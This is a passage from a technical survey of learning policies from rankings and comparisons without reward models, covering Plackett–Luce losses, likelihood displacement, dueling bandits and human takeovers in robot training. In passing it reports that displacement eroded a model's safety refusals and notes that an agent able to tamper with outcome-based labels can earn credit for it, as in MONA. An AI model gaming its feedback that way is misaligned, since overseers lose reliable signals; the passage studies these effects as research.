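The strict Plackett–Luce loss beat training on a single pair by 1.8 points on GSM8K. On the other two tests, the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The tie-aware loss was at least 3.6 points ahead of PRO on every test. Answers to the mathematics problems were either right or wrong, so the improvement there came from contrasting each right answer with all the wrong ones, not from a detailed ranking. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8 per cent with two answers per prompt to 92.0 with four, and using eight added only 0.4 points.

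A developer can also keep the Plackett–Luce model and add up the probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with what the person said. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) uses this likelihood for partial orders. In the example with two right answers, the rankings that put A and B first, in either order, have a total probability of 0.37. The sum reduces to the ordinary pair formula if the person gives only one comparison, and to the ranking form of DPO if they order every answer. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first Plackett–Luce factor because its data identify only the best answer.

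Longer rankings also give people more opportunities to make mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) allows for errors in the recorded order by adding a correction based on the worst alternative order. This order always ranks the actions from the policy's lowest score to its highest, which avoids a slow search through all possible orders. In the four-action example, the worst order is D, C, B, A, which has a likelihood of less than 0.01.

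### When the preferred action loses probability

All of these losses depend only on differences between the scores of ranked actions. The loss therefore stays the same if the probabilities of all the ranked actions shrink by the same factor and the remainder goes to unranked actions. If the odds between the ranked actions also move towards the person's ranking, the loss falls, even if the person's favourite has become less likely.

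In the earlier example, training on "B over A" raised the probability of B because each action had its own adjustable logit. In a neural network, actions share parameters. A simple network represents the state by a vector *h* and each action by a vector $w_a$, and computes the logit as the dot product $w_a\cdot h$. To favour one action over another, training moves *h* in the direction of the difference between their vectors. This also raises the logit of any other action whose vector has a positive dot product with that difference.

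Suppose the preferred action has the fixed vector (2, 1), the rejected action (2, 0) and an unranked action (−2, 3). Subtracting the rejected vector from the preferred one gives (0, 1). Adding this to *h* raises the preferred action's logit by 1 and the unranked action's by 3, and leaves the rejected action's unchanged.

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Rejected | 0.20 | 0.03 |
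| Unranked | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The odds of the preferred action over the rejected one have risen from 3:1 to about 8:1, and the loss has fallen from 0.29 to 0.12. Yet the agent now usually takes an action that no one has judged. The vectors for the preferred and rejected actions share a large first component, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference therefore contains little information about what the preferred action is like.

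Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that it happens in real language models. They ran DPO on one prompt at a time, using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and chose the preferred and rejected one-word answers themselves. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten prompts. Some of the probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". But when they trained the smaller OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply, which reversed the meaning of the answer.

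The same effect can undo safety training, even when the comparisons don't favour harmful answers. Razin and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement occurs on test data as well as training examples, with the typical likelihoods of both chosen and rejected answers falling sharply. It links the problem to how developers build preference data sets, such as UltraFeedback, in which different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better and worse answers.

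The reference policy in DPO does not prevent this. The original objective penalises any departure from the reference policy, but the penalty enters the loss only through ratios between ranked answers. The derivation guarantees the right probabilities for all answers only if the comparisons cover all of them, and a finite data set never does for a language model. *Contrastive Preference Learning* describes the same problem in robotics, where there are usually far more combinations of state and action than comparisons. Many policies therefore achieve the same loss, and some of them favour actions that never appear in the data.

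Training for longer can make the problem worse. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, notes that the pairwise logistic loss sets no finite target for the gap between two scores, so one mistaken comparison can keep pushing down a sample that is better than most of the alternatives. A loss with a finite target limits the gap but doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues saw similar drops with identity preference optimization, which replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic one.

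### Keeping probability on the preferred actions

When the action set is small enough, the most reliable remedy is to rank every action. The first Plackett–Luce factor is then the top action's probability, as the 0.3 for B was in the worked example. The likelihood of the ranking cannot exceed that factor, so a policy that gives the ranking a likelihood of 0.8 must give B a probability of at least 0.8. This bound holds for the robot at the doorway if the list contains every action it can take. Ranking eight answers to a prompt does not guarantee a minimum probability for the top answer, because the first factor is only that answer's share of the eight answers' total probability.

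For large action sets, a developer can add a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred action in its own right, as ordinary imitation does. *Contrastive Preference Learning* imitates the recorded behaviour before preference training begins and then gives the rejected segment a smaller weight. For a single action with α = 1, its prediction becomes

$$P_w=\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi(a^+\mid s)+\pi(a^-\mid s)^{w}},\qquad 0<w<1.$$

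Suppose the preferred action has a probability of 0.3 and the rejected one 0.1. The ordinary prediction is 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 if both probabilities halve. With *w* = 0.5, the same halving lowers the prediction from 0.49 to 0.40, so the loss rises and training discourages the change. This favours actions in the data, including some that people rejected, over unseen ones, which is sensible only if the recorded behaviour was reasonably good.

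Choosing better comparisons worked better than adding an imitation term in the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues. Their analysis implies that displacement is worst when the network represents the preferred and rejected answers in similar ways. To measure this, they add up the network's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, giving $H^+$ and $H^-$, and compute

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2,$$

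where the first term is a dot product and the second is a squared length. Higher scores indicate more similar answers. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the fall in refusals. This remedy conflicts with a natural way of choosing questions, which is to ask people about options that are nearly alike. Two politely worded refusals may make an informative comparison for a person and a harmful one for the network.

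An explicit penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference can also help, because it covers any action the policy is likely to take, including unranked ones. Soft Preference Optimization, an earlier language-model method that uses the same pair loss as the Dual-Feedback Actor, includes such a penalty. The developer has to sample actions from the policy during training to estimate it. The developer can also use those samples to see which actions have gained the lost probability, and people can rank the samples against the actions they preferred before.

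## Updating a policy from comparisons while it acts

A fixed set of rankings covers only the choices that came up while people were compiling it. As training changes the policy, the agent reaches new states and tries actions that nobody has ranked. Once the delivery robot learns to take the lift, it has to choose between actions on a floor it never used to visit. Rankings also go out of date if people made them assuming the agent would keep following the old policy. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes solves both problems, but people then have to be available throughout training.

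*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) reports a grid-world experiment that suggests how much fresh comparisons can matter. The agent took 20 steps on a five-by-five grid with random rewards on some squares, and each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. A program simulated a panel of 1,000 evaluators. Ordinary DPO ended with an average return of −4.13, while an online version, which gathers comparisons from the current policy, reached 1.71. Outdated data may not explain the whole gap, because ordinary DPO also had to stay close to a poor reference policy.

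### One decision, two actions at a time

The simplest problem of this kind is the *dueling bandit*, which has a single state. The learner repeatedly picks two actions, shows them to a person and observes which one the person prefers. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that *a* is preferred to *b*. If an action *a* has *p*(*a*, *b*) > 1/2 for every other action *b*, it is the *Condorcet winner*, and the learner should find it while showing as few worse actions as possible.

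Researchers measure performance during learning by *regret*, the loss that builds up over the rounds from showing actions other than the best one. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses two versions. A round adds no *weak regret* if at least one of the two actions is the Condorcet winner, but it adds no *strong regret* only if both are. Weak regret suits a setting where a user sees two suggested replies and sends the better one, while strong regret is more appropriate if the user has to put up with both. To stop accumulating strong regret, the learner must eventually compare the winner with itself. That comparison provides no new information, so the learner must already be confident that it has found the right action.

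### When no action beats all the others

A Condorcet winner may not exist. The table gives the probability that the action in each row beats the action in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | 0.55 |

Suppose most people prefer action A to B, B to C, and C to A. Then whichever action the agent settles on, most people would prefer one of the others.

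One solution is to take the action with the highest average win rate, the *Borda winner*, which is A here. The weighted vote in label ranking follows the same rule. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues that the Borda winner can be the better choice even when a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose one action beats every other 51 per cent of the time, and a second narrowly loses to it but always beats the rest. The first is the Condorcet winner, but many developers would choose the second, which is the Borda winner.

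But the average depends on which actions are on the list. Suppose A is a polite request and the developer adds a second wording that people like exactly as much. The two versions tie, so A's average falls to 0.57. C now has two opponents it usually beats, so its average rises to 0.60 and it becomes the Borda winner, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Another solution is to let the agent choose at random, with probabilities that no single action can beat. This mixture is the *von Neumann winner*. Its weights *w* satisfy

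$$\sum_a w(a)\,p(a,b)\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every action } b,$$

where an action has a probability of one half against itself. In the table, the weights are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C, and an action drawn with these probabilities wins exactly half the time against each of the three. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) prefers this definition to the *Copeland winner*, the action that beats the largest number of others, because a Copeland winner can lose to an action that is not one. Duplicates don't affect the mixture either, as *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) points out. The two wordings of A would simply share its 1/7.

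The choice of definition often matters. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compared the definitions on a collection of preference tables, and the Borda winner belonged to the von Neumann mixture in only 78 per cent of them. In the table above, the Borda winner has the smallest weight in the mixture. A robot that follows the mixture takes B two times in seven, even though nine people in ten prefer A to B, so a developer who needs predictable behaviour will probably prefer a single action.

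### A comparison in every state

When the agent makes a series of decisions, the actions it shows can affect which state comes next. A recommendation page, for example, shows a user two items and records which one the user clicks, and the items may also change what the user looks for next. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study this problem with the following protocol:

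1. Before each episode, the environment sets the probability that each action beats each other action in every state. These preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes, but not in response to what the learner does.
2. The learner chooses a policy that gives a probability to each pair of actions in each state.
3. In every state it reaches, the learner shows a pair, observes which action wins, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair.

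The loss in each state is one minus the average Borda score of the two actions, where an action's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen action there. Regret is the learner's total loss over all episodes, minus the loss of the best fixed policy. If the learner knows how actions lead to new states, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

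$$\min\big\{HT,\;(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big\},$$

where *H* is the number of steps per episode, *S* the number of states, *K* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. Once the second term is the smaller one, average regret per episode falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many episodes. Having to learn how actions lead to new states adds only terms that grow more slowly with *T*.

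If the pair had no effect on the next state, $H^3$ would become $H^2$, and for episodes of 27 steps the second term would be three times smaller. The difference comes from what the agent loses by exploring. In the example Tsuchiya and colleagues use to prove the lower bound, every comparison that helps identify the best action leaves the agent in worse states for the rest of the episode.

In each state, the main algorithm has a small probability of showing a uniformly random pair of actions for comparison. One such comparison gives a very noisy but on average correct estimate of every action's Borda score. The algorithm adds up the resulting loss estimates for each state and pair and uses these totals instead of a reward model. The results are mostly mathematical, with experiments on small artificial problems.

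Because the algorithm adds up losses over the steps of an episode, it needs people to compare the immediate merits of two actions. If they already take later consequences into account, the algorithm counts those consequences twice. The loss also measures each action only against the alternatives in the same state, so it can't show that one state is better than another, which matters when the agent can choose where to go. Suppose all four actions are equally good in a quiet corridor, while at the top of a staircase one is safe and the other three are disastrous. Each step in the corridor has a loss of 0.5, but the safe action at the staircase has a loss of only 0.125 because it beats all three alternatives, so minimising the loss favours being at the staircase.

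Comparing everything that follows an action avoids this problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, run a separate dueling bandit in each state, starting with the last step of the task and working backwards. To compare two actions, the algorithm runs a roll-out from each, using the best policy it has found for the later steps, and a person judges which roll-out went better. Since the later steps are already settled, the comparisons don't go out of date as the policy improves. The method fits no reward model, but it needs either a simulator that can start in any state or an artificial reward for reaching the state in question. That reward doesn't depend on people's preferences.

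### Win rates as advantages

A separate bandit for each state is impractical when a robot's joint angles vary continuously, because the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) instead compares trajectories that have moved apart after starting from the same state. The algorithm runs *K* trajectories from each starting state, with *K* = 8 in the experiments. For each chosen time *t*, a labeller compares every pair of trajectories still running at *t*, based on what happened from then to the end. The label $c_t^{ij}$ is +1 if trajectory *i* did better than trajectory *j* over that period, −1 if it did worse and 0 if they tied.

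The estimated advantage of the action that trajectory *i* took at time *t* is its average label:

$$\hat A_t^i=\frac{1}{n_t-1}\sum_{j\ne i}c_t^{ij},$$

where $n_t$ is the number of trajectories still running and the sum covers the others among them. If four deliveries are under way and the labels rank them without ties, their actions receive advantages of +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1. A standard reinforcement learning update then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move at once.

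The labels compare continuations, not the actions themselves, so a good action can receive a negative advantage because of a later mistake. These errors average out only over many trajectories. The labeller doesn't have to imagine how the robot will continue, because the continuation under the current policy has already happened. But when labels depend on results, an agent that can tamper with those results can earn credit for doing so, as in the *MONA* experiments.

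Another source of noise is that trajectories compared at the same time may be in very different states. A robot already beside the recipient's desk will usually beat one stuck in the lobby, whatever either does next. Yu therefore trains a critic *V* on the same labels, using a Bradley–Terry model to predict which of two states leads to the better outcome. The improved advantage subtracts the predicted label from the observed one:

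$$\tilde A_t^i=\frac{1}{n_t-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\Big[c_t^{ij}-\big(2\sigma(V(s_t^i)-V(s_t^j))-1\big)\Big].$$

If the critic gives trajectory *i* an 80 per cent chance of winning, the expected label is 0.6. Subtracting this from the actual label means a win contributes +0.4 and a loss contributes −1.6. Yu proves that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, provided that the critic has not yet trained on the current labels. If it had, its prediction would depend on the action it was being used to evaluate.

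In tests with labels that a program computed from the task's true rewards, adding the critic raised the final return on a simulated running task, HalfCheetah, from 1,481 to 2,196. On a hopping task, the gain was not statistically significant. Yu also tried using a learned model, without the observed labels, to supply the whole advantage. This version learned fastest at first but then got steadily worse, ending at 798 on the running task, because the policy learned to exploit the model's errors about actions. Yu's preferred method therefore fits a score for states instead of a reward model, and uses it only to correct labels that a judge has given.

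### What the update optimises

Policy-gradient methods train a policy by estimating how a small change in its parameters θ would affect its return. For each action taken, they compute $\psi_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, the direction that makes the action more probable, and multiply it by the return that followed, usually after subtracting a baseline. Yu's main theorem gives the corresponding expression for comparisons. With error-free labels and without the critic, the expected update is

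$$K\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\psi_t\,c_t\,u_t(G_t)\Big].$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from time *t* to the end, and *T* is the length of the trajectory. The function $u_t$ replaces a return with its win rate:

$$u_t(x)=P(G'_t<x\mid T'>t)-P(G'_t>x\mid T'>t),$$

where $G'_t$ and $T'$ belong to another trajectory of the same policy from the same start. The remaining factor, $c_t=1-(1-p_t)^{K-1}$, is the probability that at least one opponent is still running, if each has a probability $p_t$ of being so. With eight trajectories and $p_t=0.1$, it is about 0.52, so late actions that few trajectories reach have less influence.

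The method is an ordinary policy gradient that replaces each action's return with the share of opponents the action beats minus the share it loses to. An action that beats 70 per cent of its opponents and loses to the rest gets 0.4, regardless of the margins.

This is enough to identify good actions when both the environment and the later policy are deterministic. The update then orders actions by their true values, reverses a small shift from an optimal action to a worse one, and reinforces a small shift towards a better one. But a policy that is still exploring is random. In 300 random test problems with deterministic environments but random policies, the update put 2.1 per cent of action pairs in the wrong order. Yu has no proof that a neural-network policy will reach the best possible behaviour.

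### Winning often and losing badly

Random outcomes can cause more serious errors. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The safe action is better, because the gamble's average reward is −1.1. But the gamble wins 90 per cent of the comparisons and loses the rest, so its win rate, measured as wins minus losses, is 0.8.

If the policy currently gambles with probability *q*, the expected advantage of the gamble is 0.8(1 − *q*) and that of the safe action is −0.8*q*. The update therefore makes gambling more likely until the agent does it every time. Raising the occasional loss from 20 to 20,000 would change nothing, because it would still count as one lost comparison. A more accurate labeller wouldn't help, because every label in this example is already correct.

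Xu and colleagues describe the reverse error with a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and another that always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but wins only one comparison in ten. Error-free comparisons of random outcomes can also form cycles, as with the three treatments earlier. Xu and colleagues therefore assume for their algorithm that a policy with a higher expected return wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in return.

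### Which labelling errors do harm

Let Δ be the true difference between two returns, and suppose a labeller reverses the correct answer with probability *q*(|Δ|), always less than one half. Yu shows that the average label is then

$$\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\,\big(1-2q(|\Delta|)\big).$$

If every label has the same 25 per cent chance of being reversed, the expected update keeps its direction but is half as large. The individual labels vary as much as before, so the signal is harder to detect in a limited number of comparisons.

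Errors that mostly affect close comparisons do less damage, because clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. Close comparisons now count for less, which changes the expected update, but a larger return still never gets a lower average label than a smaller one.

A bias towards the first option also does not change the direction of the expected update if the options are shuffled. However, answers based on position replace answers that reflect real preferences, so the useful part of the signal shrinks in proportion to their share.

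Yu tested these errors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. A program again produced the labels, and about a quarter of them were wrong in each noisy condition. The table gives the average final return over ten training runs.

| Labels | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 262 | 258 |
| Errors on any pair | 70 | 259 |
| Errors mostly on close pairs | 258 | 261 |
| Bias towards the first option | 250 | 263 |

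Only errors spread evenly over all pairs caused a collapse, and the critic prevented that collapse. The direction of the expected update can't explain the difference, because evenly spread errors preserve that direction too. In six tests with the other kinds of error, Yu found no significant benefit from the critic, so it doesn't help with bad labels in general.

Errors on close pairs are harmless only if there are enough clear pairs to learn from. In a small trial with real judgements, Yu had a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rank written descriptions of landings. The craft also had to finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge recognised the left-hand landing in 98 per cent of relevant pairs. But a new policy crashes almost every time, so early in training the judge mostly compared crashes with each other. The first descriptions left out speed and leg contact,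 and in all five training runs the policy crashed in every episode.

Yu then added those details. The new policies met the requirement in 99 per cent of episodes that didn't end in a crash, but they landed in only 27 per cent of all episodes, compared with 92 per cent for policies trained on error-free labels. The judge was still little better than chance on crashes of similar severity. A developer should therefore test a labeller on the failures of an untrained policy, as well as on the distinction the finished policy has to respect.

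### Comparing two versions of the policy

A different way to use fresh comparisons is to change the policy slightly and ask whether it got better. Zhang and Ying call their version *zeroth-order policy gradient*. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates a direction of improvement from the results of trying different parameters, without calculating a derivative. Each update has five steps:

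1. Pick a random direction *v* in the space of the policy's *d* parameters, and make a second policy with parameters θ + μ*v*, where μ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies to get *N* pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to *M* evaluators and record the fraction $p_n$ who prefer the changed policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each fraction into an estimated difference in return, $\sigma^{-1}(p_n)$, using the inverse of the function that links returns to preferences.
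5. Change the parameters in proportion to
$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right)v.$$

Under a Bradley–Terry model, if 731 of 1,000 evaluators prefer the changed policy's trajectory, its estimated lead is 1. If only 269 prefer it, the estimate is −1 and the update moves the policy away from *v*. The method estimates only the difference between two neighbouring policies, without fitting a reward model or critic, and discards the estimate after the update.

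The algorithm can handle the gamble correctly because it averages differences in return instead of counting wins. Nine pairs with a difference of +1 and one with −20 average −1.1. The algorithm estimates the sizes of these differences from disagreement between evaluators, which works only if the evaluators are inconsistent in a known way. It also can't measure very large differences, because a panel of 1,000 evaluators would almost certainly be unanimous about both a difference of 10 and a difference of 20.

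Inconsistent labels can even correct the error in Yu's method. Suppose Yu's labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model and is so insensitive that they judge gains of 1 and losses of 20 as if they were 0.1 and 2. A winning gamble gets an average label of 0.05 and a losing one gets −0.76. The gamble's overall average is −0.03, so the update favours the safe action, whereas a perfectly accurate labeller would have taught the agent to gamble.

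The main drawback of zeroth-order policy gradient is the number of judgements it needs. In the grid world, the simulated panel judged 1,000 pairs per update, or a million judgements, to train a policy for 25 squares and four actions. The final return was 1.94, compared with 1.71 for online DPO. Zhang and Ying guarantee convergence only to a policy that small changes no longer improve, and their upper limit on the judgements needed grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the limit gives little reason to expect the method to scale to large neural networks.

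The formula linking returns to preferences is also unknown in practice. *Sign-SZPO*, a follow-up by Zhang and Ying (2025), assumes only that a larger lead in return makes a preference more likely. Evaluators compare batches of trajectories, and their majority vote determines whether the policy moves along *v* or in the opposite direction. Larger batches reduce the influence of luck. With the gamble, ten outcomes beat ten safe ones only if none is a loss, which happens 35 per cent of the time, so the vote would usually favour the safe action. Zhang and Ying nevertheless recommend small batches where possible, because people may misjudge the average of a large one.

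*SP3O* collects short segments from a recent version of the policy, estimates the difference in quality within each pair from repeated judgements, and uses this difference to adjust the probabilities of the actions in the segments. The same comparisons give every parameter its own gradient, without random changes to the policy. In three simulated robot tasks with a program as the labeller, zeroth-order policy gradient earned less reward per step as the tasks got longer, while the reward per step for *SP3O* held steady or rose.

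Its analysis also shows a cost of asking about single actions. The labeller is assumed to judge a segment by its rewards plus a guess about how the policy will do afterwards. If that guess can be wrong by up to ν, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2N}}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1},$$

where *L* is the segment length and *N* is now the total number of steps the labeller sees. An action comparison has *L* = 1, so the full error ν remains however many comparisons people make. Longer segments reduce that part, but the same viewing time then covers fewer segments, which increases the first term. In a test on the running task, the best length rose as the labeller's budget grew.

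### Preferences without an underlying return

The analyses of Yu and of Zhang and Ying assume that each trajectory has a true return, even though the learner never sees it. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its *Markov decision contest* starts with a function *M*(*x*, *y*) that measures how strongly *x* is preferred to *y*, where *x* and *y* are each an action in a particular state. The value is positive if *x* is better, and *M*(*y*, *x*) = −*M*(*x*, *y*).

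These preferences can form cycles. For example, a walking robot's behaviour at one moment might be preferred to its behaviour at another if it is better on at least two of position, speed and stability. If moment A ranks first, second and third on these criteria, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle.

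Now let *x* be a random moment from the long-run behaviour of a policy π, and *y* a random moment from that of a rival policy π′. The policy π is optimal if, for every rival,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi,\;y\sim\pi'}\big[M(x,y)\big]\ge0.$$

In other words, the average preference must not favour the rival. This is the von Neumann winner again, applied to policies instead of actions. Comparisons across states also solve the corridor and staircase problem, because people can say that a quiet moment in the corridor is better than a safe one at the top of the stairs.

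Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. They also show how to find one without comparing every policy with every other. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million policies that always take the same action in a given state, but a linear program with only 51 variables gives an exact solution.

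*Hedged Policy Iteration* is proposed for larger problems. In each round, it scores every action by how the behaviour that follows it compares with the policy's usual behaviour, then raises the probabilities of actions with high scores. When preferences form a cycle, the current policy may keep circling, so the algorithm returns a policy that reproduces the average behaviour over all rounds. According to the algorithm's bound, halving the remaining gap to an optimal policy takes at most about four times as many rounds.

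They tested neural-network versions of their algorithms on 13 simulated control tasks, two with cyclic preferences, against an earlier method that also trains a policy by comparing it with itself. They conclude that their algorithms learn significantly more efficiently, but their summary of the evidence is weaker, because it counts tasks where the new method's confidence interval was either above the old method's or overlapped it.

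In these tasks, a program supplied *M*, including the strength of each preference. A person normally says only which option is better, and could never compare every moment of one policy with every moment of another. With human feedback, a developer would probably have to fit a model to predict pairwise preferences. Colaço Carr and colleagues report similar gains with learned models of this kind. Such a model would not have to assign a reward to each option, so it could represent cyclic preferences, but it would bring back a separate network whose errors the policy can exploit.

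## Using human corrections and takeovers as comparisons

Someone supervising a robot can usually take the controls. For example, if a delivery robot tries to squeeze past a cleaning trolley, the supervisor presses a button and steers it back. The takeover implies that the supervisor's action was better in that state than the one the robot was about to take, so the developer gets a comparison without asking for one. Takeovers also tend to happen where the current policy does badly, so they provide comparisons where they are most useful for training. However, the developer has to work out which two actions the supervisor was comparing and when the robot went wrong.

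### Building the pair

A comparison needs two actions from the same state, but the robot can carry out only one. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) therefore let the policy keep proposing actions while the person drives. At every step of the takeover, their system carries out the person's action and records it with the state and the policy's proposal.

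Many robot policies plan an *action chunk*, a short sequence of movements, instead of a single command. For these policies, the preferred chunk is what the person made the robot do over the same period. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this comparison is uneven. The person adjusts to what happens along the way, while the policy fixes its chunk at the start, so longer chunks make the comparison noisier.

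The person may also never have seen the action they supposedly rejected. Tang and colleagues' program samples the robot's chunk from the policy separately, and labels it as worse even if it happens to be good. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the operator each plan in a headset. One takeover can also produce many nearly identical pairs, so PACT, the method in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps only the first step of each takeover.

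When a person takes over, they compare their own action, followed by their own driving, with the robot's action, followed by more of the robot's driving. Their action may be better only if they keep driving. For example, the first move of a three-point turn is a good choice for someone who can finish the turn, but not for a robot that can't. Training on the whole correction reduces this problem because the robot also learns the moves that follow.

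### When the mistake happened

The supervisor may take over when the robot touches the trolley, although its mistake was entering the doorway on the wrong side three seconds earlier. A pair taken from the moment of the takeover teaches the robot how to recover from that mistake rather than how to avoid it.

The simplest remedy, used in *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), is to label the robot's actions in a fixed number of steps, *K*, before a takeover as undesirable. If *K* is too large, this mislabels good actions, and if it is too small, it misses the original mistake. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) instead predicts the states the robot was heading for and applies the person's preference there too. This assumes that the correction would still be right in those states, and the paper tested the method only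 in simulation.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examined what the timing of a takeover implies, using 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it moved objects. One hypothesis was that the person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they step in, and the other was that they think it improves to a peak and then gets worse. In the tests that used the widest range of times before the takeover, scores based on steady decline predicted the time left with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for scores based on a peak. This is weak evidence about what people think, because a score trained to fall as a takeover approaches can predict the time left even if it doesn't match the person's judgement. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every earlier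 moment with every later one, so a takeover probably reveals more about the last few seconds than about the whole run.

Wang and Fitzgerald's method fits functions that approximate the person's hidden reward, so it is not reward-free. It scores a stretch of behaviour by averaging over its moments, much as a reward model adds up rewards. The method doesn't train a policy, so the study can't show whether these comparisons would improve a robot's behaviour.

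### What silence implies

Most of the time, the supervisor does not intervene, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the robot's behaviour agrees with human preferences. *Action Preference Optimization* goes further and gives the robot's uninterrupted actions, except those just before a takeover, the same label as an expert's demonstrations.

A supervisor who doesn't intervene may have looked away, reacted too slowly or decided that a clumsy movement wasn't worth correcting. The lack of intervention shows at most that the action was tolerable, not that it was better than any particular alternative, so it doesn't provide a pair of actions to compare.

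Letting go of the controls is a clearer signal if the person can see what the robot will do next. In Jiang and colleagues' system, the operator lets go when the displayed plan looks acceptable. The system then leaves that plan out of the rejected chunks but doesn't record it as preferred to anything else.

### What the methods fit

All four main methods represent a score, not just comparisons, so none is reward-free in the strictest sense. They differ in where they put it.

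| Method | What the comparisons train | How reward-free it is |
|---|---|---|
| Preview-based correction | The policy | Score only inside the policy |
| Proxy Value Propagation | A critic | Critic, but no reward |
| PACT | A critic and the policy | Not reward-free, since it uses a task reward |
| PreferenceFlow | A separate scoring network | Close to a reward model |

### Correcting a plan before the robot carries it out

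Jiang and colleagues use a headset that displays the planned path of the robot's gripper in the room. Every half second, the policy makes a new plan for the next 1.5 seconds. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. New plans keep appearing during the takeover. The system pairs each rejected plan $A^-$ with the next 1.5 seconds of actual movement, $A^+$.

The pairs train the policy directly. Some of these policies produce a chunk by gradually removing noise and don't provide a convenient probability for it. The method therefore uses the imitation loss ℓ, which measures how badly the policy reproduces a chunk, in place of a log-probability:

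$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}=-\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(A^-)-\ell_\theta(A^+)]\big)\big].$$

The policy also continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

A human operator corrected a real robot arm on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove, and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each policy learned from five episodes with corrections, and the researchers tested it 25 times. The average success rate was 70.3 per cent, compared with 44.0 for HG-DAgger, an older method that imitates the corrections. With X-VLA, a larger pretrained policy, the rate on three of the tasks was 76.9 per cent, compared with 57.8 for HG-DAgger.

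These comparisons change both the training method and the use of previews, because HG-DAgger learned from corrections made without a preview. The researchers separated the two effects in tests with the fewest demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, and "mixed" means two episodes with previews and three without.

| Corrections | Training | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
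|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | Imitation | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 | 37 |
| No preview | Preference loss | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Preview | Imitation | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Preview | Preference loss | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 | 54 |
| Mixed | Imitation | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 | 52 |
| Mixed | Preference loss | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The preference loss beat imitation only when all the corrections came from previews. When the corrections came from a mixture of sources, imitation still worked almost as well, but the preference loss failed badly. A developer who can't collect corrections consistently would therefore be safer with imitation.

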